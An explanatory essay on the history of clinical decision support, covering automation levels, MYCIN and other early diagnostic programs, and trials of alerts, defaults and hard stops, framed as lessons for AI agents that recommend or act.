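# What the history of clinical decision support shows about AI that recommends and AI that acts

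## What clinical decision support is, and the steps from advice to action

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations. Hospitals and clinics have had some version of it since the 1970s, and it has often been right and sometimes badly wrong. Most of it advises, as when a doctor reads a warning about a drug before deciding whether to prescribe it. A small part of it acts, changing a treatment or sending out a diagnosis before any clinician has agreed. Developers of AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions themselves) now face much the same choice between recommending and acting.

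According to ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, an overview from the US government's office for health information technology, clinical decision support software needs medical knowledge in a form computers can use, information about the individual patient, and a system that combines the two in real time. Besides alerts, ONC's list of tools includes order sets (bundles of orders for one condition), summaries of patient data, documentation templates and help with diagnosis.

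The combining step is usually simple. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) explains that in traditional systems, people write medical knowledge as if-then rules. The software retrieves the patient's data, checks whether the "if" part holds, and produces the "then" part. Other systems use machine learning to find statistical patterns in past data, and a clinician may be unable to trace why these systems made a recommendation.

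Most decision support now runs inside the electronic health record, the computer system where a clinic or hospital keeps patient data and clinicians place orders. The eCQI Resource Center's *Electronic health record (EHR)*, a US government definition, includes diagnoses, medications, allergies, vital signs and laboratory results among these data. Entering orders electronically is called computerised order entry, and the system sends each order straight to its recipient, such as the pharmacy.

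A prescription goes through ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. Order entry matters here because about 90% of inpatient medication errors arose in the first two stages, according to a classic study cited in *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019) from PSNet, a US patient-safety site. PSNet also reports a 2013 meta-analysis in which computerised ordering cut the likelihood of a prescribing error by 48% compared with paper. Many errors hurt nobody, though, and PSNet calls the effect on actual harm from drugs "less clear".

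### From consultation programs to rules inside the record

The programs of the 1970s were standalone. The best known, MYCIN, advised on antibiotics. According to a comparison of designs in *Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) for preventive management of COPD patients*, a hospital could install such a program just by copying it, but the user had to type in every finding, which took time. Early developers expected these systems to eventually replace the clinician's decision-making, according to *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*. Miller and Masarie (1990) rejected that idea in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. They attributed the programs' limited use partly to the model in which the doctor brings a case to the machine and waits for the answer.

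As electronic records spread in the 1990s and 2000s, developers moved the rules into them, a shift that *Harnessing the power of clinical decision support systems* describes in its history of the field. A stand-alone program helps only a doctor who already suspects a problem and consults it, but a rule inside the record already has the data, so it saves typing and can also warn a doctor who suspects nothing. However, the rules became tied to one vendor's record and hard to share. Later designs tried to fix this with standard formats for the rules or with decision support as a separate service that any record can query.

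Unrequested warnings led to alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many warnings, especially irrelevant ones, start to ignore even the critical ones. Besides warning clinicians, software connected to the order screen could fill in an order, block one, or place one.

### One potassium result, eight steps

Potassium in the blood helps keep the heartbeat regular. The normal range is roughly 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre, and below 2.5 a patient is at risk of a fatal heart rhythm disturbance. The treatment is potassium, by mouth or through a drip, but giving too much too quickly can stop the heart. A hospital patient on furosemide, a drug that clears excess fluid and makes the kidneys lose potassium, might have a level of 2.4 in this morning's blood sample.

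At the first step, display, the number appears in the record, perhaps in red. The doctor makes every decision, including whether to open the page.

A reminder adds a line to the patient's summary or the day's task list, such as "potassium low, consider replacement." It doesn't interrupt the doctor, who still decides what to do, but whoever set the threshold for showing the line has already made a smaller decision. Sutton and colleagues describe a program used in intensive care that reminded nurses to measure blood glucose on a schedule fitted to each patient. Episodes of low blood sugar became less frequent.

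Now the doctor orders another dose of furosemide, and an interruptive alert fills the screen, which the doctor must answer or dismiss before continuing. (*The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* calls such alerts "active" and those that require no response "passive".) Going ahead with the furosemide despite the alert is called an override. The doctor still chooses the treatment, but can no longer choose whether to think about potassium at that moment.

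With a default order, the doctor opens the order page and finds potassium chloride already ticked, with a dose and a rate. The order goes ahead unless the doctor changes it. The doctor still formally makes the decision by signing the page, but from this step on, a doctor who pays no attention gives potassium instead of giving none. A milder form is routine. The typical system PSNet describes suggests a dose, route and frequency once the clinician has picked the drug.

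A hard stop is an alert that blocks an order and that the clinician cannot override from the screen. For example, the software may block an order for furosemide while the last potassium result is below 2.5. This overrules the doctor on that order, so it is more than advice, although it looks like the alert two steps back with one button missing. Suppose the patient also has fluid in the lungs and needs the furosemide now, with potassium running alongside. Even a doctor who knows this must phone the pharmacy or find a way around the block while the patient waits. The hard stop also does nothing to correct the low potassium.

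Hospitals restrict some orders by rule, though an unnecessary blood test is much easier to refuse than a diuretic. Sutton and colleagues report that a children's heart intensive care unit limited routine blood panels to one every 24 hours, with projected savings of $717,538 a year and no rise in deaths or length of stay.

At the next step, the software acts unless the doctor cancels. It places the potassium order itself and notifies the doctor that the order will take effect in 30 minutes. The software makes the decision, and the doctor can veto it only if they read the message in time, which a surgeon in the middle of an operation can't realistically do.

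When the software acts and reports afterwards, a pump starts the potassium infusion and the doctor then gets a message. The doctor can stop the infusion but can't remove the potassium already given. When the software acts without reporting, the pump raises and lowers the rate through the night and records the changes in a log that may go unread. No clinician decides on any particular dose. People made their decisions earlier, when they designed and approved the device and when a clinician connected the patient to it.

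A pump like that would be a closed-loop system, which measures the patient, calculates and delivers a treatment, then measures again. This is defensible only because the second measurement shows when a dose was too large, as long as the sensor works. In hospital pharmacies, "closed loop" instead means a chain of connected computer systems, from the prescription to a barcode check at the bedside, in which people still choose the drug.

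### Scales of automation

Engineers had a scale for the steps from advice to action well before hospitals needed one. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels from full human control to full computer control. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the levels in 2000, and Shneiderman (2020) reproduces that version in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. The table paraphrases it and matches each level to the potassium example.

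| Level | What the computer does | Nearest equivalent for the potassium result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision or the action | The bare number on display |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | A menu of all potassium preparations |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | A short order set for low potassium |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A reminder or alert that names a treatment |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A default order, once the doctor signs |
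| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action unless cancelled |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action reported afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs only if asked | Action without report, with a log the doctor can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs only if it decides to | Action without report, except when the software's own rules trigger a message |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Action without report or any means of stopping it |

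The hard stop has no row because none of the scale's ten levels describes a computer that can block a person's action. Level 6 covers the reverse case, in which the person can veto the computer. This gap may be part of why blocked orders are so easily mistaken for strong advice.

The bare number on display also fits the scale awkwardly, because it sits at level 1 even though a laboratory analyser measured the potassium and a computer network delivered the result with hardly any human work. The 2000 revision deals with this by splitting a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. For the potassium result, these stages are measuring the level; recognising that 2.4 is dangerous in a patient on furosemide; choosing a preparation, dose and rate; and running the drip. A reminder automates only the first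 two stages, while a closed-loop pump automates all four.

Choosing can be the easy stage to automate when the right answer is already written down. Hospitals in Germany often switch newly admitted patients from their usual drugs to equivalents that the hospital stocks. A hospital in Heidelberg, where one in five of these substitutions were wrong, built an algorithm to choose the substitutes. Sutton and colleagues report that it could handle 91.6% of 202 cases automatically, with no errors. That is only about 185 switches, so an algorithm with a true error rate of 1.5% could plausibly have produced the same result.

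The levels have many critics, including Sheridan, who remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects that the scale treats control as a fixed quantity, so the person must lose whatever control the computer gains. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and argues that good design can score high on both. The potassium example partly supports this. A pump with a visible rate, a stated reason and a stop button may give a doctor better control than a default order buried among forty others, even though the pump is higher on the scale. But Shneiderman also accepts that some devices, such as implantable defibrillators, have to act too fast for anyone to intervene. The levels are a poor measure of how much control anyone has, but they work well as labels for who must agree before something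 happens, which is how developers now use similar levels for AI agents.

A system at one level also need not be on its way to the next. Jamieson and Goldfarb argue in *Clinical considerations when applying machine learning to decision-support tasks versus automation* that decision support is not "automation lite". Its success depends on whether a busy clinician can understand and trust the output, and they argue that full automation removes those problems. They expect automation where making a prediction takes people time and effort, where someone can decide in advance what to do with it, and where the surrounding work barely changes. Their example is radiology, where software took over typing dictated reports well before it took over reading images. Potassium replacement only partly meets these conditions. A hospital can write the dosing table in advance, but a patient with failing kidneys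 needs a different table.

That contrast is too simple for the steps between advice and action, though. Software that acts unless cancelled keeps every difficulty of decision support and adds a deadline, because someone has half an hour to read the notice, understand it and decide whether to step in.

### How often a warning is right

Any step beyond displaying information needs a rule for identifying patients with a given problem, and three measures describe how well the rule does this. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem whom the rule flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the problem whom the rule does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the problem.

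Clinicians who answer alerts see only the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, and it depends heavily on how common the problem is. Suppose a rule predicts which patients will have dangerously low potassium by tomorrow, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On a ward where 10 of 1,000 patients will develop it, the rule flags 9 of the 10 but also flags 99 of the other 990, so 9 of its 108 alerts, or one in twelve, are right. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 will develop it, the same rule produces 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so half are right. A vendor can truthfully advertise the same sensitivity and specificity to both wards, but doctors on the first will soon learn to dismiss the alerts.

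Each kind of evidence on advice and action can answer a different question. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tested the quality of diagnostic programs' advice by comparing it with that of human experts on the same cases. Randomised trials of reminders, alerts, blocked orders and defaults can show whether software changed what clinicians did, and sometimes whether patients were better off. Hospital records show how often clinicians override alerts, but it is harder to tell from them how often the clinicians were right to. In laboratory experiments, researchers deliberately give wrong advice and count how many people follow it. Device trials test whether, and for which tasks, patients do better when treatment doesn't wait for a clinician. Statutes, court cases and mock juries bear on who pays when a doctor follows bad advice or ignores good advice. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing show what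 conditions a state attaches before it lets software act. Usage data from general-purpose AI agents can show whether people who can refuse an action ever do.

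## Tests of the early diagnostic programs against experts

MYCIN, the antibiotic adviser of the 1970s, did well in a blinded comparison with specialists but never entered routine use on a hospital ward. A group of doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University developed it to address a real problem. A doctor who suspects a blood infection often has to choose a drug before the laboratory can identify the bacterium. A sample may show growth within 12 hours, but identification takes 24 to 48 hours or more. Prescribing also had much room for improvement. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, cite an estimate that one in four Americans received penicillin in a single year, and that almost 90% of those prescriptions were unnecessary.

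### How MYCIN worked

In 1975 MYCIN had about 200 if-then rules. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, reports that the programmers got the rules by discussing difficult patients with infectious disease specialists, because asking the specialists to state everything they knew had proved useless. One rule that Davis and colleagues print is roughly this: if the patient has a primary bacteraemia (a type of bloodstream infection), the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

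The program applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from the question and working back to the facts. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on a fact it didn't yet have, such as where the bacteria got in, finding that fact became a new goal with its own rules to check. When no rule could settle a goal, the program asked the doctor. For laboratory results, it asked first and tried to deduce the answer only if the doctor didn't have it. Because the program asked the questions, doctors could answer in a word or two, and the software never had to understand a description of the patient in the doctor's own words.

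The 0.7 in the rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a conclusion. In a sample consultation that Davis and colleagues reproduce, a doctor describes a 55-year-old man with a primary bacteraemia and a positive blood culture, and answers with a certainty of 0.6 that the bacteria entered through the gut. When a rule had several conditions, MYCIN took the lowest certainty among them, here 0.6, and multiplied it by the rule's certainty factor. The *Bacteroides* rule therefore contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

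Often two rules supported the same organism, and MYCIN combined their strengths, x and y, as x + y(1 − x). With 0.4 and 0.6, this gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. The first rule covers 0.4 of the distance to certainty, and the second covers 0.6 of what remains. The order makes no difference, and the total can't pass 1.

The factors measure changes in belief, so a result of 0.76 doesn't mean that 76% of such patients have the organism. The book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, acknowledges that the specialists who set the factors had also mixed in how dangerous it would be to leave an organism untreated. A worse problem is that the formula treats all evidence as independent. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people died in the Chernobyl disaster. The three reports should persuade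 us less once we learn that they all rest on one telephone interview, but the formula counts each in full. Ten overlapping findings of strength 0.4 would give a diagnosis a certainty factor of 0.994. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) adds that the formula was inconsistent with the developers' original definition of a certainty factor.

In practice this seems to have mattered surprisingly little. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book, reports that two members of the project, Clancey and Cooper, varied the certainty factors widely and found that the program's decisions on meningitis cases barely changed. The likely reason is that MYCIN had to find a group of plausible organisms and choose drugs that would cover them all, rather than identify the one responsible. For the 55-year-old man, it asked 48 questions, listed six organisms and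 recommended two drugs.

A doctor could interrupt MYCIN's questions by typing WHY, and the program would display the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed that rule's conclusion, and so on up the chain. HOW went down the chain, showing which rules had established a fact or would be used to pursue it. These commands traced the computation faithfully but didn't explain why the rules held. A doctor who asked why gut entry suggests *Bacteroides* would see the rule again, without the biology behind it. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, judges the traces inadequate for most purposes other than debugging.

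### Three evaluations of MYCIN

In the first evaluation, reported in Shortliffe's 1974 dissertation, five Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteraemia and approved just under 75% of it. In the second, ten specialists, half from outside Stanford, were given 15 patients' charts. The developers had refined the rules considerably by then, and approval was again about 75%.

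The developers found this discouraging, because they had wanted at least 90% before letting anyone use the program on patients. But they could not tell from either study whether 75% was bad, because nobody had asked the same judges to rate a human specialist. The judges also knew they were assessing a computer, and some marked it down for being one. One commented that a computer lacks an adequate sense of how sick a patient is.

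The third evaluation fixed both problems. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with nine human prescribers on ten cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The 1984 book reprints the study, lightly edited, as *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's meningitis rules picked difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. Five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary, and MYCIN used the same summaries. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had actually received.

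Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that any came from a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist thought it was equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative to it.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the therapy, out of 10 | Cases in which the therapy missed a treatable organism |
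|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

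MYCIN ranked first, but it led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. Each case supplied eight ratings, so swapping one case for another could easily have reversed the order. The last column is also uncertain, because a program that missed a treatable organism in a quarter of such cases would still have no misses in ten cases about one time in eighteen.

I think the more interesting limit is the judges.

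Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, reanalysed the ratings in 1979, and *The Problem of Evaluation* gives his results. Pairs of judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. Since the judges accepted just over half of the prescriptions, two people rating at random would have agreed about half the time. The judges did not reach a two-thirds majority either way on 53 of the 100 prescriptions. In 37 of the 800 ratings a judge contradicted himself, for example by accepting a treatment from one prescriber and rejecting the identical treatment from another.

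Some of this was a difference of style. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN recommended penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four would have added a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's recommendation unacceptable. The judges' ratings also did not always match results. Faculty member 5 received the lowest ratings of the five faculty members but never missed a treatable organism, while faculty member 1 was rated second overall and missed one.

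Letsinger also scored the judges against each other by matching their own recommendations to prescriptions that their colleagues had rated. The judges averaged about 70%, and half of them beat MYCIN. The comparison favors the judges, because they could look through the ten prescriptions before making their own recommendations. Still, it suggests that 65% was close to the highest score anyone could expect from this panel, and that the 90% target had been unrealistic.

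The study supports the fairly modest claim that, on hard cases, specialists who didn't know the source of the prescriptions found MYCIN's about as acceptable as those of Stanford's specialists. MYCIN was also more sparing with drugs than the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors had avoided misses partly by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, when one or none would have been enough in six of those eight. But no practising doctor used MYCIN in the study, and no patient was treated on its advice. It ran on tidy summaries that someone else had prepared, so the results don't show how well it would work when a tired resident had to supply the facts.

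### Abdominal pain in Leeds, and INTERNIST-1

A program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain did reach hospitals. De Dombal's group in Leeds, which first reported on it in 1972, used Bayes' theorem instead of if-then rules. The method starts with how common each possible diagnosis is and adjusts for how often each finding occurs in patients with that diagnosis. If one in four patients with a certain kind of pain has appendicitis, the odds of appendicitis are 1 to 3. A finding present in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of the others triples those odds, making them even. A second such finding triples them again to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

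This simple version assumes that findings are independent within each disease, so it can double-count evidence too. MYCIN's developers had argued that the Bayesian approach "becomes unworkable" in any realistic system. The Leeds program is good evidence against that claim, at least for a narrow problem. Wyatt, citing the 1986 multicentre study by Adams and colleagues, reports that the program used 55 findings and halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery.

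Those are much better measures than a panel's approval, because they describe what happened to patients whose doctors had the program. But they don't show how much the arithmetic itself helped. Doctors who use a program like this have to look for the same findings in every patient and record them in the same way, and that discipline might improve diagnosis by itself.

Better advice helps only where bad decisions are the problem. Wyatt describes a program meant to improve the care of emergency room patients with chest pain. The program hardly helped, because most of the delays and errors came from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit.

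INTERNIST-1 was far more ambitious, covering about 600 diseases. Jack Myers, a general internist, spent 15 years developing it from his own clinical experience. In 1982, Miller and colleagues tested it on selected hard cases from the medical literature, comparing its diagnoses with the published ones. (*The Problem of Evaluation*, which describes the test, calls the program CADUCEUS, the name of its successor.) A published diagnosis is a firmer standard than the opinions of a divided panel, but journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a test on them is a poor guide to how a program would do with ordinary patients.

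### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers in the 1984 book, says they could have begun clinical testing with relatively little extra effort, but held back because they knew doctors would find the program unacceptable for practical reasons. This differs from the common story that fear of lawsuits kept MYCIN out of hospitals.

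A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building, but the project lacked the money to connect to them. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The program needed an expensive machine running a specialised programming language, and it covered only bacteraemia and meningitis. Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, so few had a reason to put up with these drawbacks.

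Two of the project's infectious disease specialists were leaving Stanford, funding to add more medical rules was hard to get, and the computer scientists admit they had lost interest in putting the program into practice. They stopped active work on it in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

In the book, *Major Lessons from This Work* does mention liability, but as a reason why doctors need explanations, since a doctor who prescribes without understanding the alternatives may be negligent. Yu and colleagues had listed legal implications among the questions still open in 1979. Developers' recollections aren't neutral evidence, but these developers mostly blame themselves, which makes their accounts easier to believe.

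The group's next program, ONCOCIN, is a better test of the legal explanation. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer treatment studies, where a wrong dose can be as dangerous as a wrong antibiotic. It went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981, at the same university and under the same law as its predecessor. Doctors entered data on a special 21-key pad, using a layout that copied the paper form they would otherwise have filled in by hand. This took five to seven minutes, and they could then accept or change the recommended treatment. They used the program despite any worries about lawsuits. The comparison isn't perfect, because cancer specialists had helped to build ONCOCIN and it followed written treatment plans, but its use fits the developers' account much better than the legal one.

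### What doctors said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe, of the Stanford group, also surveyed 146 physicians for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (first published in 1981). Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and local doctors who received the questionnaire by post. The physicians rated possible features of an advisory program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

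The doctors gave their highest rating, 1.42, to a program's ability to explain its advice. They rated never making an incorrect diagnosis at −0.45, so they didn't demand perfection. They most firmly rejected the idea that a program should become the standard for acceptable practice, which they rated at −0.80. On a separate scale of expectations, they thought serious legal and ethical problems such as malpractice were slightly unlikely.

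Two other answers are hard to reconcile with MYCIN's history. Requiring little effort to learn or use scored only 0.35, and replacing typing with voice commands scored 0.26. Yet MYCIN had explanations, the feature doctors ranked highest, and its developers gave up on clinical use largely because of the effort and typing it required. The doctors cared somewhat about convenience, since they ranked portability and easy access second, at 1.14. But most of them were imagining a program they had never had to use on a busy day, and people often misjudge which annoyances will make them give up on something. The sample also came from around one university, and more than half had chosen to attend a course on the subject.

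### The argument against the "Greek Oracle"

Faster computers and better keyboards would have solved some of MYCIN's problems, but not the one Miller and Masarie criticized as the "Greek Oracle" approach. MYCIN did the diagnostic reasoning and left the doctor to supply facts. A doctor who knew the crucial fact about a patient could not volunteer it and had to wait for the program to ask.

That wastes what the doctor knows, including things too obvious for anyone to have written down as a rule. As a trick, the computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, and the program accepted it.

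The alternative is to leave the reasoning to the doctor and have the program help where it can. Wyatt writes that this requires linking the program to the patient's record and having it reason forward from the data already there. The Stanford group tried something similar with a later version of ONCOCIN, in which the doctor first stated a treatment plan and the program interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own.

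Wyatt also doubts that diagnosis was the right target. When researchers gave doctors online access to the medical literature, 6% of the doctors' searches were about diagnosis and 41% were about the choice of treatment. A 1998 review of randomised trials found that diagnostic programs improved clinical practice in one of five trials, while programs that advised on treatment or prevention improved it in 33 of 45.

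## Trials of reminders, alerts, blocked orders and defaults

While the Stanford group was writing MYCIN's rules, Clement McDonald at Indiana University was working on a simpler program that reminded doctors of things they already knew. *Protocol-Based Computer Reminders, the Quality of Care and the Non-Perfectability of Man* (1976) reports his test of the program on nine doctors. Most of its 390 rules covered conditions treated by drugs, such as high blood pressure, or caused by them, such as liver damage. Each doctor worked with the reminders for part of the study and without them for the rest. The doctors acted on 51% of 327 events when the program reminded them, and on 22% of 385 events when it didn't.

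The same doctors worked under both conditions, so differences in training can't explain the gap. McDonald blamed most of the missed events on the limits of people as data processors. A doctor with a full waiting room overlooks a slightly abnormal liver test in a thick chart, and more teaching won't fix that. The study was small, though, and measured whether doctors acted, not whether their patients did better.

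### The average effect across trials

Later trials found much smaller gains on average. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised, covering 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group 39.4% of patients received that care, so the software brought the figure to about 45%.

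The average gain is a poor predictor for any particular hospital. The most successful quarter of trials reported gains between 10 and 62 points, and chance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between trials. Trials in children's care reported gains 14.7 points larger than the rest, but there were only nine of them. Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation, even after allowing for this difference and for how often clinicians already gave the recommended care.

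Far fewer trials measured what happened to patients. Thirty reported a yes-or-no clinical result, such as reaching a blood pressure target, having a bleed or dying. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better.

Trial size partly explains this. Suppose a treatment prevents one heart attack for every 50 people who take it, and a reminder gets it to an extra 5.8 patients in every 100. The reminder then prevents about one heart attack per 860 patients. The median trial had 2,237 patients, about half of them in the group with the software, so the expected difference between the groups would be one or two heart attacks. Counting heart attacks in a trial that size can't distinguish a useful reminder from a useless one, which is a good reason to count prescriptions instead. But prescriptions are a fair substitute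 only if the treatment helps the additional patients who get it.

Kwan and colleagues also checked which features were associated with larger gains. The table lists some of the features they checked, including those a designer might expect to matter most.

| Feature of the software | Trials with the feature | Extra gain, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician must acknowledge the advice and record a reason | 20 | 4.8 | 0.1 to 9.6 |
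| The clinician can carry out the recommended action through the software | 58 | 4.4 | 0.9 to 7.9 |
| The advice interrupts the clinician | 55 | 3.2 | −0.4 to 6.7 |
| The designers considered alert fatigue | 17 | 1.7 | −3.5 to 6.8 |
| Users helped to develop the software | 7 | 0.1 | −7.3 to 7.5 |
| The appearance varies with urgency | 3 | −0.5 | −11.4 to 10.4 |

This table alone is not enough evidence for designing an alert. Each trial compared software with no software, so comparing features means comparing trials from different hospitals, diseases and decades. Kwan and colleagues tested 28 features of the software and the studies, and at the usual threshold one or two of those would look important by chance. Neither of the two strongest features in the table remained in their final statistical model. The intervals at the bottom are so wide that consulting users could help a great deal or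 not at all.

A simpler explanation for small effects is that clinicians often don't use the advice. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) searched for studies published from 2000 to 2020 that measured uptake. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes their main result, an average uptake of 34.2%. Only 12.4% of the studies that otherwise qualified reported uptake. When a trial finds no benefit and doesn't report uptake, a reader can't tell whether the advice didn't help or clinicians didn't use it.

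### Kidney-injury alerts

Even when clinicians notice an alert and change what they do, patients are sometimes no better off. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, causes no symptoms of its own, and clinicians often miss it. Software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Many hospitals in the US and Britain introduced automatic alerts for it, assuming that earlier recognition would lead to better care.

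Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested that assumption on 6,030 inpatients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The record system randomly assigned each patient to alerts or usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever anyone who could write orders opened the patient's chart. It had an option to add the diagnosis to the problem list and a link to a set of low-risk tests. Once someone agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the pop-up stopped appearing for them for 48 hours.

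Clinicians ordered a fluid drip within a day for 38.4% of the alert group and 34.8% of the patients whose doctors saw no alert. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of the alert group and 63% of the others. But 21.3% of the alert group had worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of the others.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group (15.6%) died within 14 days, compared with 33 of 386 (8.6%) under usual care. At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower in the alert group. Across the whole trial, the rate was 8.9% in both groups.

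This result does not prove that the alerts killed people. The researchers had planned to compare individual hospitals, and grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, so a large difference between one pair of groups is less surprising than it looks. Wilson and colleagues also looked for a mechanism, including extra fluids, drug exposures and the number of other alerts, and found none. They call the result "hypothesis generating".

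The increase in deaths should still be taken seriously. In the two years before the trial, the death rate after kidney injury at those two hospitals was also 8.6%, so the comparison group's rate wasn't unusually low. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58, which is still an increase. The researchers suggest that an alert might distract doctors from something more important or prompt unnecessary action. This alert could easily have done both, because it flagged a problem that has no proven remedy and recommended no treatment for the particular patient. The trial is strong evidence that these alerts did no good overall, and a serious reason to worry that advice alone may do harm.

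The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because they judged that an alert carried minimal risk. Hospitals had assumed the same when they installed such alerts without a trial.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury progressed less often in patients whose doctors received alerts. The results seem to depend a lot on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a later trial report, counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, while the three earlier randomised trials were less favourable.

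The same gap appears for prescribing alerts in general. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found better prescribing in 50 of 56 studies without randomisation but in 8 of 13 randomised trials. Most of the 56 compared a hospital before and after it installed an alert, and 40 of them did not account for the time of year. Hospitals also tend to install an alert just after noticing a problem, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without the alert.

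### Making an order hard to place

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania thought that clinicians ignored alerts because ignoring them was easy. They studied the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which strengthens warfarin's effect and makes bleeding much more likely. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was one of "the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

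The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened when a clinician ordered both drugs, as was already the hospitals' practice. In the other group, the software blocked the second order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop". They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

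Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). This difference of almost 44 points is far above the average gain Kwan's team found for decision support, but the two results aren't strictly comparable because Strom's team counted alerts and Kwan's counted patients.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm. The board had at first refused to approve the study because the block seemed to it so obviously effective that leaving some clinicians without it would be unethical.

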